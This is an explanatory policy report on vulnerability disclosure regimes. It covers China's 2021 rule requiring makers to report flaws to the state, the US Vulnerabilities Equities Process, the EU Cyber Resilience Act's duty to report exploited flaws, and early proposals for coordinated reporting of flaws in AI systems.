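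There is still a good defense of what Calif did. A small company that knows of a dangerous flaw cannot vet every government, and the five it chose already have channels for sharing classified information with one another. They also protect networks that attackers would be likely to target first. Warning Beijing might have revealed the flaw to a state that attacks those networks, and a Chinese company might not have been able to keep it from its government, because China has required makers to report vulnerabilities to the state since 2021. Some American companies did accept a similar risk for years. Microsoft, for example, gave certain Chinese security firms early details of its patches. But Calif's choice did not keep anyone waiting for long, because the patches were public within days of its warnings, for users in China as well as elsewhere.

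This defense is strongest when the embargo is short and ends in a patch for everyone. It would be weaker for an AI capability finding, because no patch would end the head start of those told first. Nearly every country would also have systems to protect, so almost all of them, including the rivals the finder least wants to inform, would pass FIRST's test of who can help with the repair.

FIRST describes a middle way for flaws that affect too many vendors to keep quiet. The finder or maker publicly announces that a repair is coming, which product it concerns and how bad the damage could be, but not the type of flaw. In April 2016 the OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, gave five days' notice in this way before it released patches for several serious flaws. Engineers in every country could clear their schedules, and no government received more information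 than any other. A similar notice about Java would have carried more risk in November 2026, because attackers would have known which code to search, and Luong had needed only an hour to find the flaw.

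## China's 2021 rule on reporting vulnerabilities to the state

Calif chose which governments to warn about Java4Shell, but a Chinese company that finds a flaw in its own product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, whether or not it has a patch. This duty comes from the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities. MIIT issued them in July 2021 with China's internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and they took effect on 1 September 2021. Their official purpose is to get flaws fixed, but critics outside China suspect that the state uses the reports to supply its hackers with zero-days.

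### Who has to report

According to many accounts, anyone who discovers a vulnerability must report it. *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist* shortly before the rule took effect, lists reporting within two days among the obligations of makers and of other parties in China that discover vulnerabilities. Duan and Xie (2021) describe a narrower duty in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a summary for clients of the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

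| Who | Report to the ministry | Other main duties | Fine for an organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of hardware and software | Required within two days | Verify and repair the flaw, warn users, tell the maker of any faulty component | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Network operators | Not required | Verify and repair flaws in their own systems | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 1 million for critical infrastructure |
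| Researchers and others who find or publish flaws | Encouraged | Obey the limits on publication, prevent leaks | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

The fines apply only if the offender refuses to correct the breach or the breach has severe consequences. The largest fine for a maker is only about $70,000, though managers can be liable too. The authorities can also close the website or revoke the license of an organization that publishes flaws unlawfully.

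The distinction between makers and operators affects many companies because, as the law firm Garrigues points out, most run a computer network of some kind and therefore count as network operators. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) write that companies must report flaws in the products they use as well as those they make. But Duan and Xie list no such duty for operators.

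Independent researchers have no explicit duty to tell the state either. In HackerOne's English version of the *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, Article 6 "encourages" people to notify the product's maker. The rule also encourages them to report to four official databases. One of these belongs to the China Information Security Assessment Center, which Cary and Del Rosso tie to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service.

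A researcher who tells only the maker obeys the rule, but the ministry will usually hear of the flaw anyway, because the maker must then report it within two days. Cary and Del Rosso conclude from this that the state now collects nearly all the vulnerabilities discovered in China, which is probably too strong. The duty covers foreign companies that do business in China, and some comply, but a foreign maker with no business there has little reason to report. Outsiders also cannot count the Chinese makers that fail to report.

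### What researchers may publish, and to whom

Article 9 limits what finders may do with a vulnerability. Duan and Xie's summary includes these restrictions:

- They may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. If they think early publication is necessary, they must assess the matter jointly with the maker and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which then control publication.
- When they do publish, they must include a repair or a way to reduce the risk.
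- They may not exaggerate the danger, or publish tools meant for attacks. Cary and Del Rosso take this to cover proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is real.
- During major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish any flaw in a product.
- They may not give undisclosed details to any foreign organization or person other than the product's maker.

In coordinated disclosure, it is normal to wait for a patch and to withhold attack code for a while. China's rule is unusual because the finder cannot threaten to publish. A researcher in China who enforced a deadline like Project Zero's against a maker with no patch would break the law.

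The rule sets no fixed deadline for makers to repair flaws. When the ministry consulted on a draft in 2019, DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a trade association for technology companies, objected that fixed repair dates would force makers to fix flaws in the order they arrived instead of starting with the most dangerous. According to Duan and Xie's summary, the final rule requires makers only to act "in a timely manner", so there is a firm deadline for telling the state about a flaw but none for telling the public.

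Some early descriptions made the rule sound stricter than it is. In Duan and Xie's account, Article 9 requires the Chinese authorities to assess only vulnerabilities that are published before they are repaired. According to The Strategist, nobody may disclose any vulnerability publicly until the authorities have assessed it. Article 4 bans collecting, selling or publishing vulnerability information only when this is done unlawfully. The Record's 2021 news report *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* described it as banning these activities altogether, which would outlaw most security research.

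The ban on telling foreigners is still a serious obstacle when the same flaw affects many companies' products. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in OpenJDK may report it to the project, since the project is the maker, but she is barred from asking CERT/CC to coordinate the response and from warning a foreign maker of security software. Both would have a claim to early notice under FIRST's guidelines.

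### Where a report goes

MIIT collects these reports through a platform called NVDB, which does not publish them. Article 7 requires the platform to share them with a notification center of the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC is not connected to the American CERT/CC. It runs a separate database, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), and distributes the database's contents to partner organizations.

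Cary and Del Rosso worked out who these partners are from membership lists, the database's charter and CNCERT/CC's annual report. Most have an obvious defensive use for the data, which they build into security services for customers. But the partners also include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that earlier reporting linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. Another is a center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defense.

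The route from the ministry to these organizations is well documented, but claims about what they do with the reports are inferences. Cary and Del Rosso argue that a body with an offensive mission would be negligent if it ignored such a source. They also cite a 2022 report in which Microsoft observed China-based hacking groups using more zero-days and called the new rule a "likely" cause. They concede that this was less than a year of data. The groups may also have used more zero-days because they bought or found more themselves.

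Outsiders also cannot tell how much each partner sees, or how early. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can log in to NVDB, and Cary and Del Rosso could not establish which permissions a user needs to read other users' reports. It is therefore likely, but not proven, that the intelligence service receives unpatched flaws by this route.

The MSS has a more direct source in its own database, CNNVD, which had 151 partner companies in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, including at least five critical ones. Cary and Del Rosso added up the requirements for all three tiers and calculated that the partners must supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including 141 critical ones. The actual numbers could be higher, or lower if companies miss their quotas.

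Companies voluntarily join CNNVD, the database run by the MSS, and it existed before the 2021 rule, so repealing the rule would not end this supply of vulnerability reports. Its contributors do overlap with those of the ministry's databases. Cary and Del Rosso found 103 companies on the ministry databases' membership lists, and 48 of them also contribute to CNNVD.

### Log4Shell and Alibaba

The best-known dispute over the rule came within four months. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record events. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered that an attacker could take control of a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. He reported the flaw, later named Log4Shell, to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. In December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud on its threat-sharing platform for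 six months. According to a ZDNet report that Cary and Del Rosso cite, it did so because the company had failed to report the flaw to the ministry.

The engineer had followed coordinated disclosure practice, as Article 6 encourages. Alibaba Cloud did not make Log4j, so as a finder it had no clear duty to report the flaw within two days. It may have had that duty as a maker if its own products included the faulty component. As a partner in the platform, it may also have promised to do more than the law required.

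Cary and Del Rosso take the episode as a sign that researchers must in fact report flaws in other companies' code. It is weak evidence of a legal duty, because the penalty was the loss of a partnership rather than a fine under the rule, but it is better evidence of how companies are likely to behave. A large cloud company depends on the ministry's goodwill in many other matters, and after December 2021 its lawyers would probably advise engineers to treat "encouraged" as "required".

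### Faster repairs or a stockpile

The stated purpose of makers' duties under the rule is defensive. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) summarizes them as meant to ensure that makers patch flaws promptly and help users take precautions. When the ministry published the 2019 draft, it said it wanted to implement China's Cybersecurity Law and strengthen the management of vulnerabilities, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019).

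The Strategist argues that critics have overlooked this purpose, and that China had good reason to worry. In 2015 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 found vulnerabilities in 43.9% of more than two million websites, and the owners fixed only 4.7% of them after a warning. The situation had improved by 2019, though the evidence comes from a much smaller sample. A legal duty to repair known flaws is a sensible response to owners who ignore warnings.

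The reason for telling the state within two days is less obvious, since the maker already knows about the flaw and has to write the patch. Cary and Del Rosso suggest that security companies with access to the reports could legitimately use them to write rules that detect an attack before a patch exists. Few American firms can do this for flaws that others have found. The team behind the ministry's database for mobile apps also helps companies that are slow to fix flaws.

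Cary and Del Rosso nevertheless doubt that early collection helps defense much, because makers usually patch quickly. They cite the security company Mandiant's average of nine days for 2018 and 2019. The Zero Day Initiative's advisories suggest a typical wait of more than three months. If the longer wait is more accurate, an early report gives defenders more time to prepare and an intelligence service more time to attack.

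The suspicion of stockpiling is based partly on events in 2017. That year, the police ministry stopped Chinese researchers from traveling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning large prizes for finding flaws that makers then fixed. The head of Qihoo 360 said vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China. The security company Recorded Future also examined publication dates in the MSS database. The Strategist reports that the database took 13 days on average to publish a vulnerability but consistently much longer for the most dangerous ones, and that Chinese hackers exploited one of those during the delay.

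In 2018, the winner of the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, found a way to break into Apple's products. Apple received a report in the usual way, but according to The Strategist, the method was used for espionage almost from the moment it was discovered until Apple issued a fix. Telling the maker about a flaw therefore does not prevent a state from using it before it is fixed. The case makes it likely that reports made under the 2021 rule are used similarly, but it predates the rule and cannot show that they have been.

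Evidence from after the rule is mixed. CNVD's section on industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations, published a few hundred vulnerabilities a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the makers of these systems were not receiving reports from the ministry, since otherwise they would have issued patches and CNVD would have published the flaws. This is plausible, but the numbers would also have fallen if CNVD had changed what it chose to publish. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry's database but received no reports back about flaws that others had found in them. It also said it was hearing much less from researchers in China. This account fits the fall in publications, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single anonymous company.

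Chinese researchers' reports to foreign makers may also have declined for reasons other than the rule, such as American sanctions. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Atlantic Council study, measured whether laws affect the supply of vulnerability research. As Cary and Del Rosso summarize it, Chinese researchers were a significant source of the world's disclosures. The study also found that reports from certain Chinese companies dropped significantly before the rule, after the United States put those companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

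The rule probably serves both to get flaws repaired and to build a stockpile of them for the Chinese state. If the state only wanted a stockpile, it would not order makers to repair the flaws or let researchers report them to foreign companies. But it also forbids Chinese researchers from warning a foreign coordinator and lets an intelligence office receive the data, which it would have less reason to do if it only wanted repairs. "Stockpile" is also slightly misleading, because patches keep reducing the supply. The rule gives the state advance notice of a steady stream of flaws. The American and European governments also have procedures for vulnerabilities they hold, but they don't obtain them by requiring every company to report within two days of discovery.

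### Microsoft cuts back its advance notice

Foreign companies have had to decide how much to tell firms that may pass information to the Chinese state. Microsoft gave Chinese security firms early details about vulnerabilities through its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies in many countries time to update their products.

In July 2025 hackers broke into organizations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state and looked into whether details had leaked from its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies early information about vulnerabilities. In August Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including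 China. Those members would instead get a general written description when the patch came out. Nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese member leaked the SharePoint flaws.

Microsoft's criterion does not fit the 2021 rule neatly, because a Chinese security firm that hears about a flaw in SharePoint is not the maker and so, on Duan and Xie's reading, has no duty to report it within two days. Membership in CNNVD is arguably a greater concern. The intelligence service expects its top-tier partners to answer requests for information quickly and to give early warning of at least ten critical vulnerabilities that they see attackers using. A firm in both CNNVD and Microsoft's program would have a strong commercial reason to share what Microsoft told it, and a foreign company could not easily check whether it had.

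Chinese banks and hospitals also run Microsoft software, and the restriction gives their security suppliers less time to prepare for attacks by criminals who study each new patch.

### The rule in 2026

The rule itself does not seem to have changed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation around the world, records its adoption and entry into force but no later amendment. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still include it in China's current framework in their contribution to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for legal practitioners.

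Enforcement around the rule has become stricter. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), the authorities can now fine a company for breaching its general security duties without first ordering it to correct the problem or proving any damage. The amendments also widen the state's power to act against conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. Since 1 October, new police rules have covered makers of network products as well as operators. National Law Review's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026) lists the repair of known vulnerabilities among what inspectors check. Police can also probe many companies' systems remotely after three days' notice. These powers somewhat support the defensive reading, because they press companies to repair flaws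 as well as report them.

The ministry has also strengthened ties between its own vulnerability platform, NVDB, and private ones. On 10 November 2026, NVDB and 17 other platforms signed a pact that NVDB had organized, according to *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The pact's 18 articles cover how platforms manage users and how they collect, assess, handle and publish vulnerabilities. Alibaba Cloud, which the ministry had suspended five years earlier, runs two of the platforms that signed.

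In 2023, Cary and Del Rosso found five databases under NVDB, covering general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology for government use, connected vehicles and mobile apps. None was for AI products. But the rule applies to software in general, so the maker of an AI product very likely has to report an ordinary security flaw in it, such as a bug that exposes users' conversations. It is less clear that the duty covers a trick like the nerve-agent poem, which violates the maker's policy but doesn't involve breaking into a system.

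The same duties apply to bugs that AI systems find in other software, because they depend on who makes the product, not on how someone found the flaw. Huawei says in IT之家's *AI 挖掘的漏洞报告存在误报，华为终端安全奖励计划要求提交前进行人工分析和验证* (2026) that it received many AI-assisted reports about its devices during the year. Most included a proof of concept, but some were still false alarms. Huawei now requires a person to verify each finding before submitting it, and may ban an account after five invalid reports. A maker in this position may struggle to separate real flaws from false ones within two days, and could send the ministry many reports that nobody has properly checked.

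### The same order applied to capability findings

The 2021 rule probably does not cover capability findings, because a model that can write attacks may have no vulnerability of its own. China's duty to report cybersecurity incidents, which can require a report within one to four hours, does not cover them either. According to Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, an incident must be an event that causes harm, and a test result has not harmed anyone.

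Suppose, though, that a state required the same sequence of reporting for AI capability findings. China is not known to plan this, and any government could do it. A developer discovers that its unreleased model can find and exploit weaknesses in the software of power stations. Within two days it tells a ministry, which passes the finding to the police, the national emergency team and, through the team's partners, perhaps an intelligence service. One benefit is that the state could then warn its own power companies early.

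A researcher in China may publish a software vulnerability once the maker has repaired it, but for a capability finding there may never be anything that counts as a repair. Without one, publication would depend entirely on the ministries' permission. The exception for foreign makers lets a Chinese researcher warn Apple about a flaw in an iPhone, but it would not cover a finding about a Chinese developer's model. The ban would therefore stop the researcher from warning foreign power companies, which would need the warning most.

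The state's head start would also last longer, since no patch would end it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes draft Chinese export controls from October 2026 that would require a license to send the unpublished weights, source code or training techniques of leading models abroad. A detailed capability report might contain some of the same information, so a cautious developer would probably omit that information or not send the report.

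Microsoft reduced what it told Chinese firms about vulnerabilities because it thought their government might hear of it. Foreign AI developers could likewise share less with any country that demanded to see every finding first. That country would then learn more about its own companies' models but less about foreign ones.

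## How the United States and the European Union handle vulnerabilities known to the state

China orders companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. American agencies discover or buy their own, and a board of officials from across the government decides which ones to disclose. The European Union has also required reporting since September 2026, but only of flaws that attackers are already using.

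### The US equities process

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) dates from 2010, but the public learned of it only in 2014. After researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, denied this and revealed the process as evidence that the government normally disclosed the flaws it found. But the agencies had failed to follow the process until 2013, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the hacking newsletter Zero Day. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the newsletter that the NSA had reviewed its discoveries internally without properly involving the other agencies.

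The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the current public rules. Ten bodies sit on the review board: the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA. The NSA, which has much to gain from keeping flaws secret, takes part through the Department of Defense and handles every submission as the board's secretariat.

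An agency must submit a vulnerability that is newly discovered and not publicly known, and recommend either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members, who then have five business days to respond. They vote if they cannot agree. If the board decides to disclose the vulnerability, the agency has seven business days to tell the product's maker. If the board keeps it secret, it reviews that decision every year, and within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the vulnerability.

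The charter lists four groups of considerations but gives them no weights:

- Defense: how widely people use the product, how easily others could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would actually install a patch.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: how useful the flaw is, and whether the agencies have another way to get the same result.
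- Commerce: what would happen to the government's relations with companies if they learned that it had known.
- International partnerships: the same question about friendly governments.

The government's default is to disclose a flaw unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Between disclosure and silence, the board can also limit how agencies use the flaw, give protective advice to selected organizations, inform the maker indirectly or secretly tell allied governments. Telling allies resembles Calif's early warning to the Five Eyes about Java4Shell, except that a patch does not have to be on the way.

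Zero Day describes exemptions from the board's review for flaws that an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement or receives from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. The agency only has to report these flaws to the board's chair. This is a large gap, because a seller typically demands confidentiality when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The board therefore does not review some of the flaws that other hackers are most likely to have.

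Based on another exemption in the charter, CISA assures people that the flaws they report to it stay out of the process. Without this exemption, a researcher who asked CISA for help might be giving the NSA a new way into other people's computers. If a product's maker doesn't respond, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, even without a patch, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

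### What the published count leaves out

The only annual figures the US government has released are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were submitted to the board for the first time that year, and the other ten were ones the board had decided in earlier years to keep secret.

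The page does not give the number of vulnerabilities the board reviewed, so this number alone doesn't show how often the government chooses disclosure. Officials used to claim that they disclosed more than 90% of the vulnerabilities that went through review. The 29 disclosures would match that claim if the board considered 32 new vulnerabilities that year, but would be only 10% of the total if it considered 290. The page also does not give the number of exempt vulnerabilities, the severity of any flaw or how long the government had kept the ten older ones.

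The law also requires the page to state how many of the disclosed flaws the makers patched. ODNI wrote that the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. The agencies therefore cannot tell from their own records how often disclosure led to a patch, which is its main purpose.

Zero Day reports that ODNI should have published such figures back to 2018, and no later edition appears to be public. Congress's intelligence committees receive a longer classified report. The office of Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 page, considers even this too little for proper oversight. An aide pointed out that the public doesn't know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

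The annual report is also the only part of the process that Congress has written into law. A president can change the rest, including the default of disclosure, by notifying the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University and former CISA strategist, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

### EternalBlue and the argument over retention

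EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and warned Microsoft after learning of its theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April.

On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread between unpatched computers without anyone clicking on anything. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. The United States later blamed North Korea. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the tool to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

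The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry began, so slow installation was partly responsible for the damage. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, users would have had years to install the patch instead of two months. The late warning still helped, because without it WannaCry might have spread before any patch existed. The case also involved theft, a danger that rediscovery rates do not measure. Nobody needed to find the flaw again because thieves had taken a working exploit.

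Public pressure after the Shadow Brokers' leaks contributed to the release of the new charter that November (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret when the charter was released. *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) quotes his argument that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked."

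Joyce has a point. If a foreign spy agency is preparing to attack a power grid from well-protected computers, a secret flaw in the software on those computers may be the only way for the United States to find out in time. Disclosing the flaw would protect American users of the same software, but it would also protect the spies. Rival governments would keep their own zero-days, so the United States would lose a source of intelligence without getting an equivalent concession.

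Critics reply that the board cannot estimate the risk well enough to make this trade. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and previously worked on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft finds it hard to know where its code is used. Other companies build it into medical devices, bank machines and industrial equipment. If a software maker cannot trace all the machines at risk, a board of government officials probably can't either.

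The longer a government keeps a vulnerability secret, the more likely someone else is to find it. Zero Day cites RAND's finding that vulnerabilities in one set offered to the US government generally survived for seven years or more. Even at RAND's low rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, someone else has about a one-in-three chance of finding a flaw that the government keeps for seven years. The intelligence case for secrecy is therefore much stronger when an agency needs a flaw for one operation and then discloses it than when it keeps the flaw indefinitely.

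AI has further weakened the case for long retention. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the coming surge in AI-discovered vulnerabilities requires changes to the process. AI shortens the time that secrecy protects users, as it does during an embargo. An agency with a good model may also be able to replace a disclosed flaw more easily, so it gives up less by disclosing it. However, a board that gives its members five days to consider each flaw would struggle to review thousands.

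### The European duty to report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for hardware and software on the European market. Since 11 September 2026, its Article 14 has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security, such as an attacker taking over the system that delivers updates.

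A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone has used it maliciously without the system owner's permission. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a zero-day nobody is known to have exploited does not have to be reported just because it is a zero-day. Java4Shell would therefore not have triggered the duty to report when Calif reported it. The deadlines start once the maker is reasonably certain, after a quick initial assessment, that exploitation or an incident has occurred.

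| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

The early warning can be very short, as long as it names the EU countries where the maker knows the product is available. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment, the measures the maker has taken and the steps users can take. The maker must also inform affected users, and sometimes all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The reporting duty covers products already on the market and applies wherever the maker is based, so a Chinese company that sells routers in Germany may have to report the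 same flaw to a European authority within one day and to Beijing within two.

Most of the Act, including its general duty to repair vulnerabilities, applies only from December 2027. For the fifteen months before that, European makers must report exploited flaws to the authorities, but the Act does not yet oblige them to fix those flaws. China's rule imposed both duties at the same time.

### Who receives the reports

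A maker reports through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the maker has its main European office, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That CSIRT then forwards it to its counterparts in every member state where the product is available, which could be all 27 for widely sold software.

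The first CSIRT may delay forwarding a report if wider sharing would do more harm than good and confidentiality rules between the teams would not solve the problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) also requires at least one of these conditions:

- The maker expects to provide a fix or other protection within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough detail for someone to build an attack.
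- The CSIRT can share part of the report, and that part is enough for the other teams to protect their countries.
- The CSIRT is coordinating a private disclosure, and the parties have not yet agreed to share it more widely.

The CSIRT that receives a report may also withhold it from another CSIRT that has been hacked or cannot keep secrets, or stop using the platform while it is compromised. In each case the delay may last only as long as strictly necessary. The maker can ask for a delay, but the receiving CSIRT decides whether to grant one.

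The Act restricts ENISA's copy only in rarer cases, such as when immediate sharing would harm the "essential interests" of the first CSIRT's country. ENISA then learns what kind of product and exploit are involved but does not receive the full notification until later. If it sees a risk to the whole European market, it can recommend that the CSIRT share the report. Of everything in the Act, a government could most easily use the essential-interests exception to hoard vulnerabilities, since its own officials are the people most likely to decide what those interests are.

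### The experts' objection

In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, security experts from companies and research groups asked the EU to reconsider the reporting duty (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*, 2023). They feared that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a constantly updated list of unpatched software. EDRi had raised the same concern in an open letter that June (*Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less*, 2023).

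The October letter in Computer Weekly describes two dangers. Thieves could steal the reports, as they had stolen secrets from some of the best-protected organizations. Even a report without full technical details might help them, because a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a flaw after learning that it exists. Governments could also use the reports for spying, since the draft did not forbid this and almost no EU country had transparent oversight.

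Theft is a serious danger, as EternalBlue showed, though a short notice is less useful to a thief than a finished tool. Spying is a somewhat smaller concern under this law than under China's, because a European maker only has to report a flaw once somebody is already attacking with it, and by then it may not stay secret for long. But an intelligence service could still use the flaw until users install a patch, especially against targets the original attackers had ignored.

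The final law guards against theft better than against spying. The European Commission's original draft would have required reports to go to ENISA within 24 hours and let ENISA pass them on. The final version keeps the 24-hour deadline but requires very little in the first message, which goes to a national CSIRT as well as ENISA, and it allows the delays described above. Its definition of exploitation also leaves out good-faith research, but its reporting articles contain no express ban on using a report for intelligence or attack.

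Experience since September 2026 is too limited to settle the dispute. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes some practical limits. The platform launched in English only, and makers have to type each notification into a web form. It will accept voluntary reports later, and organizations that support open-source projects will not have to report until December 2027. ENISA does not appear to have published the number of reports so far. Nobody has publicly reported a theft from the platform, but victims often discover such thefts late, and a government that used a report for spying is unlikely to disclose it.

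### Comparing the two procedures

| | US equities process | EU reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| What must be reported? | Unknown flaws that government agencies discover or obtain, with exemptions | Flaws in a maker's products that attackers are already using |
| Does a repair already exist? | Usually not, because the maker doesn't know about the flaw | Often not at the first report, but the maker knows and can start work |
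| Is the recipient separate from offensive agencies? | No, the NSA and CIA take part in the decision | It depends on the country |

The second row matters most to users. A European maker can repair a flaw whatever the authorities do with its report. Under the American process, the maker can't start until the government tells it about the flaw or someone else finds it. A government's decision to withhold a flaw therefore leaves users exposed for longer in the United States, although more governments see the reports under the European law.

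Neither the United States nor the European Union fully separates government defenders from government hackers. France runs its national CSIRT from an agency with no offensive mission. Spain has one public response team inside its intelligence service and another outside it. Even a fully separate team could pass a vulnerability report to a national spy agency unless domestic law prevented it, and a company in another country would probably never find out.

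In the United States, CISA's exemption clearly separates flaws that researchers report from the equities process, but a new channel may blur that separation. In 2026 the White House set up Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, jointly manage it. Gold Eagle sends flaws to makers through CISA's usual disclosure platform, which suggests its purpose is defensive. But the Department of War also includes the NSA and the military's hackers, so participants would have good reason to ask for a written promise that Gold Eagle's reports will stay out of the equities process.

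More than one country hoards vulnerabilities. The United States openly acknowledges that it keeps some, and there is official evidence of this in the ten it disclosed after first deciding to keep them. China's intelligence service likely receives unpatched flaws through the 2021 rule. Britain published its own equities process in 2018, and Healey and Daniel observe that most governments conduct offensive cyber operations. The United States has been more open than China about how it decides what to keep, but a foreign government cannot tell from one year's count whether American practice matches the charter.

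Neither procedure would require a government to disclose an AI capability finding. Suppose an American government institute tests an unreleased model, and the model finds fifty unknown flaws in power station software. The equities board could review those flaws and might decide to disclose them all. It would not have to consider disclosing the model's ability to find them, because that ability is not itself a vulnerability. The European duty would not apply either, because nobody has used the flaws in an attack. The government could tell the makers about all fifty flaws and satisfy its own rules without telling the rest of the world about the more important discovery, the model's ability to find such flaws.

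## Proposals for reporting flaws in AI systems

Since 2025, researchers have borrowed heavily from coordinated disclosure in proposing ways to report AI flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in a chatbot may not know whom to tell, because several companies' models can share the flaw and many products may run on those models. A government institute that finds flaws in power station software, by contrast, knows which companies make the software. Schemes for reporting dangerous capabilities are separate from these proposals.

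### Reports, legal protection and a coordination center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders who find AI flaws lack the reporting channels and legal protection that software researchers have. The paper has 34 authors, from fields including machine learning, law and software security.

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposes a standard form for researchers to report flaws. The form would include the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policy it violates, and tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw lies in the model's answers, the report should also give statistics on how often it appears. Researchers would follow rules of engagement, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy.

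Under these proposals, AI companies would accept reports about safety and bias as well as security. They would also promise "safe harbor", a commitment not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and careful testing may involve both. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the protection as also covering account bans, since a company can stop a researcher's work without suing.

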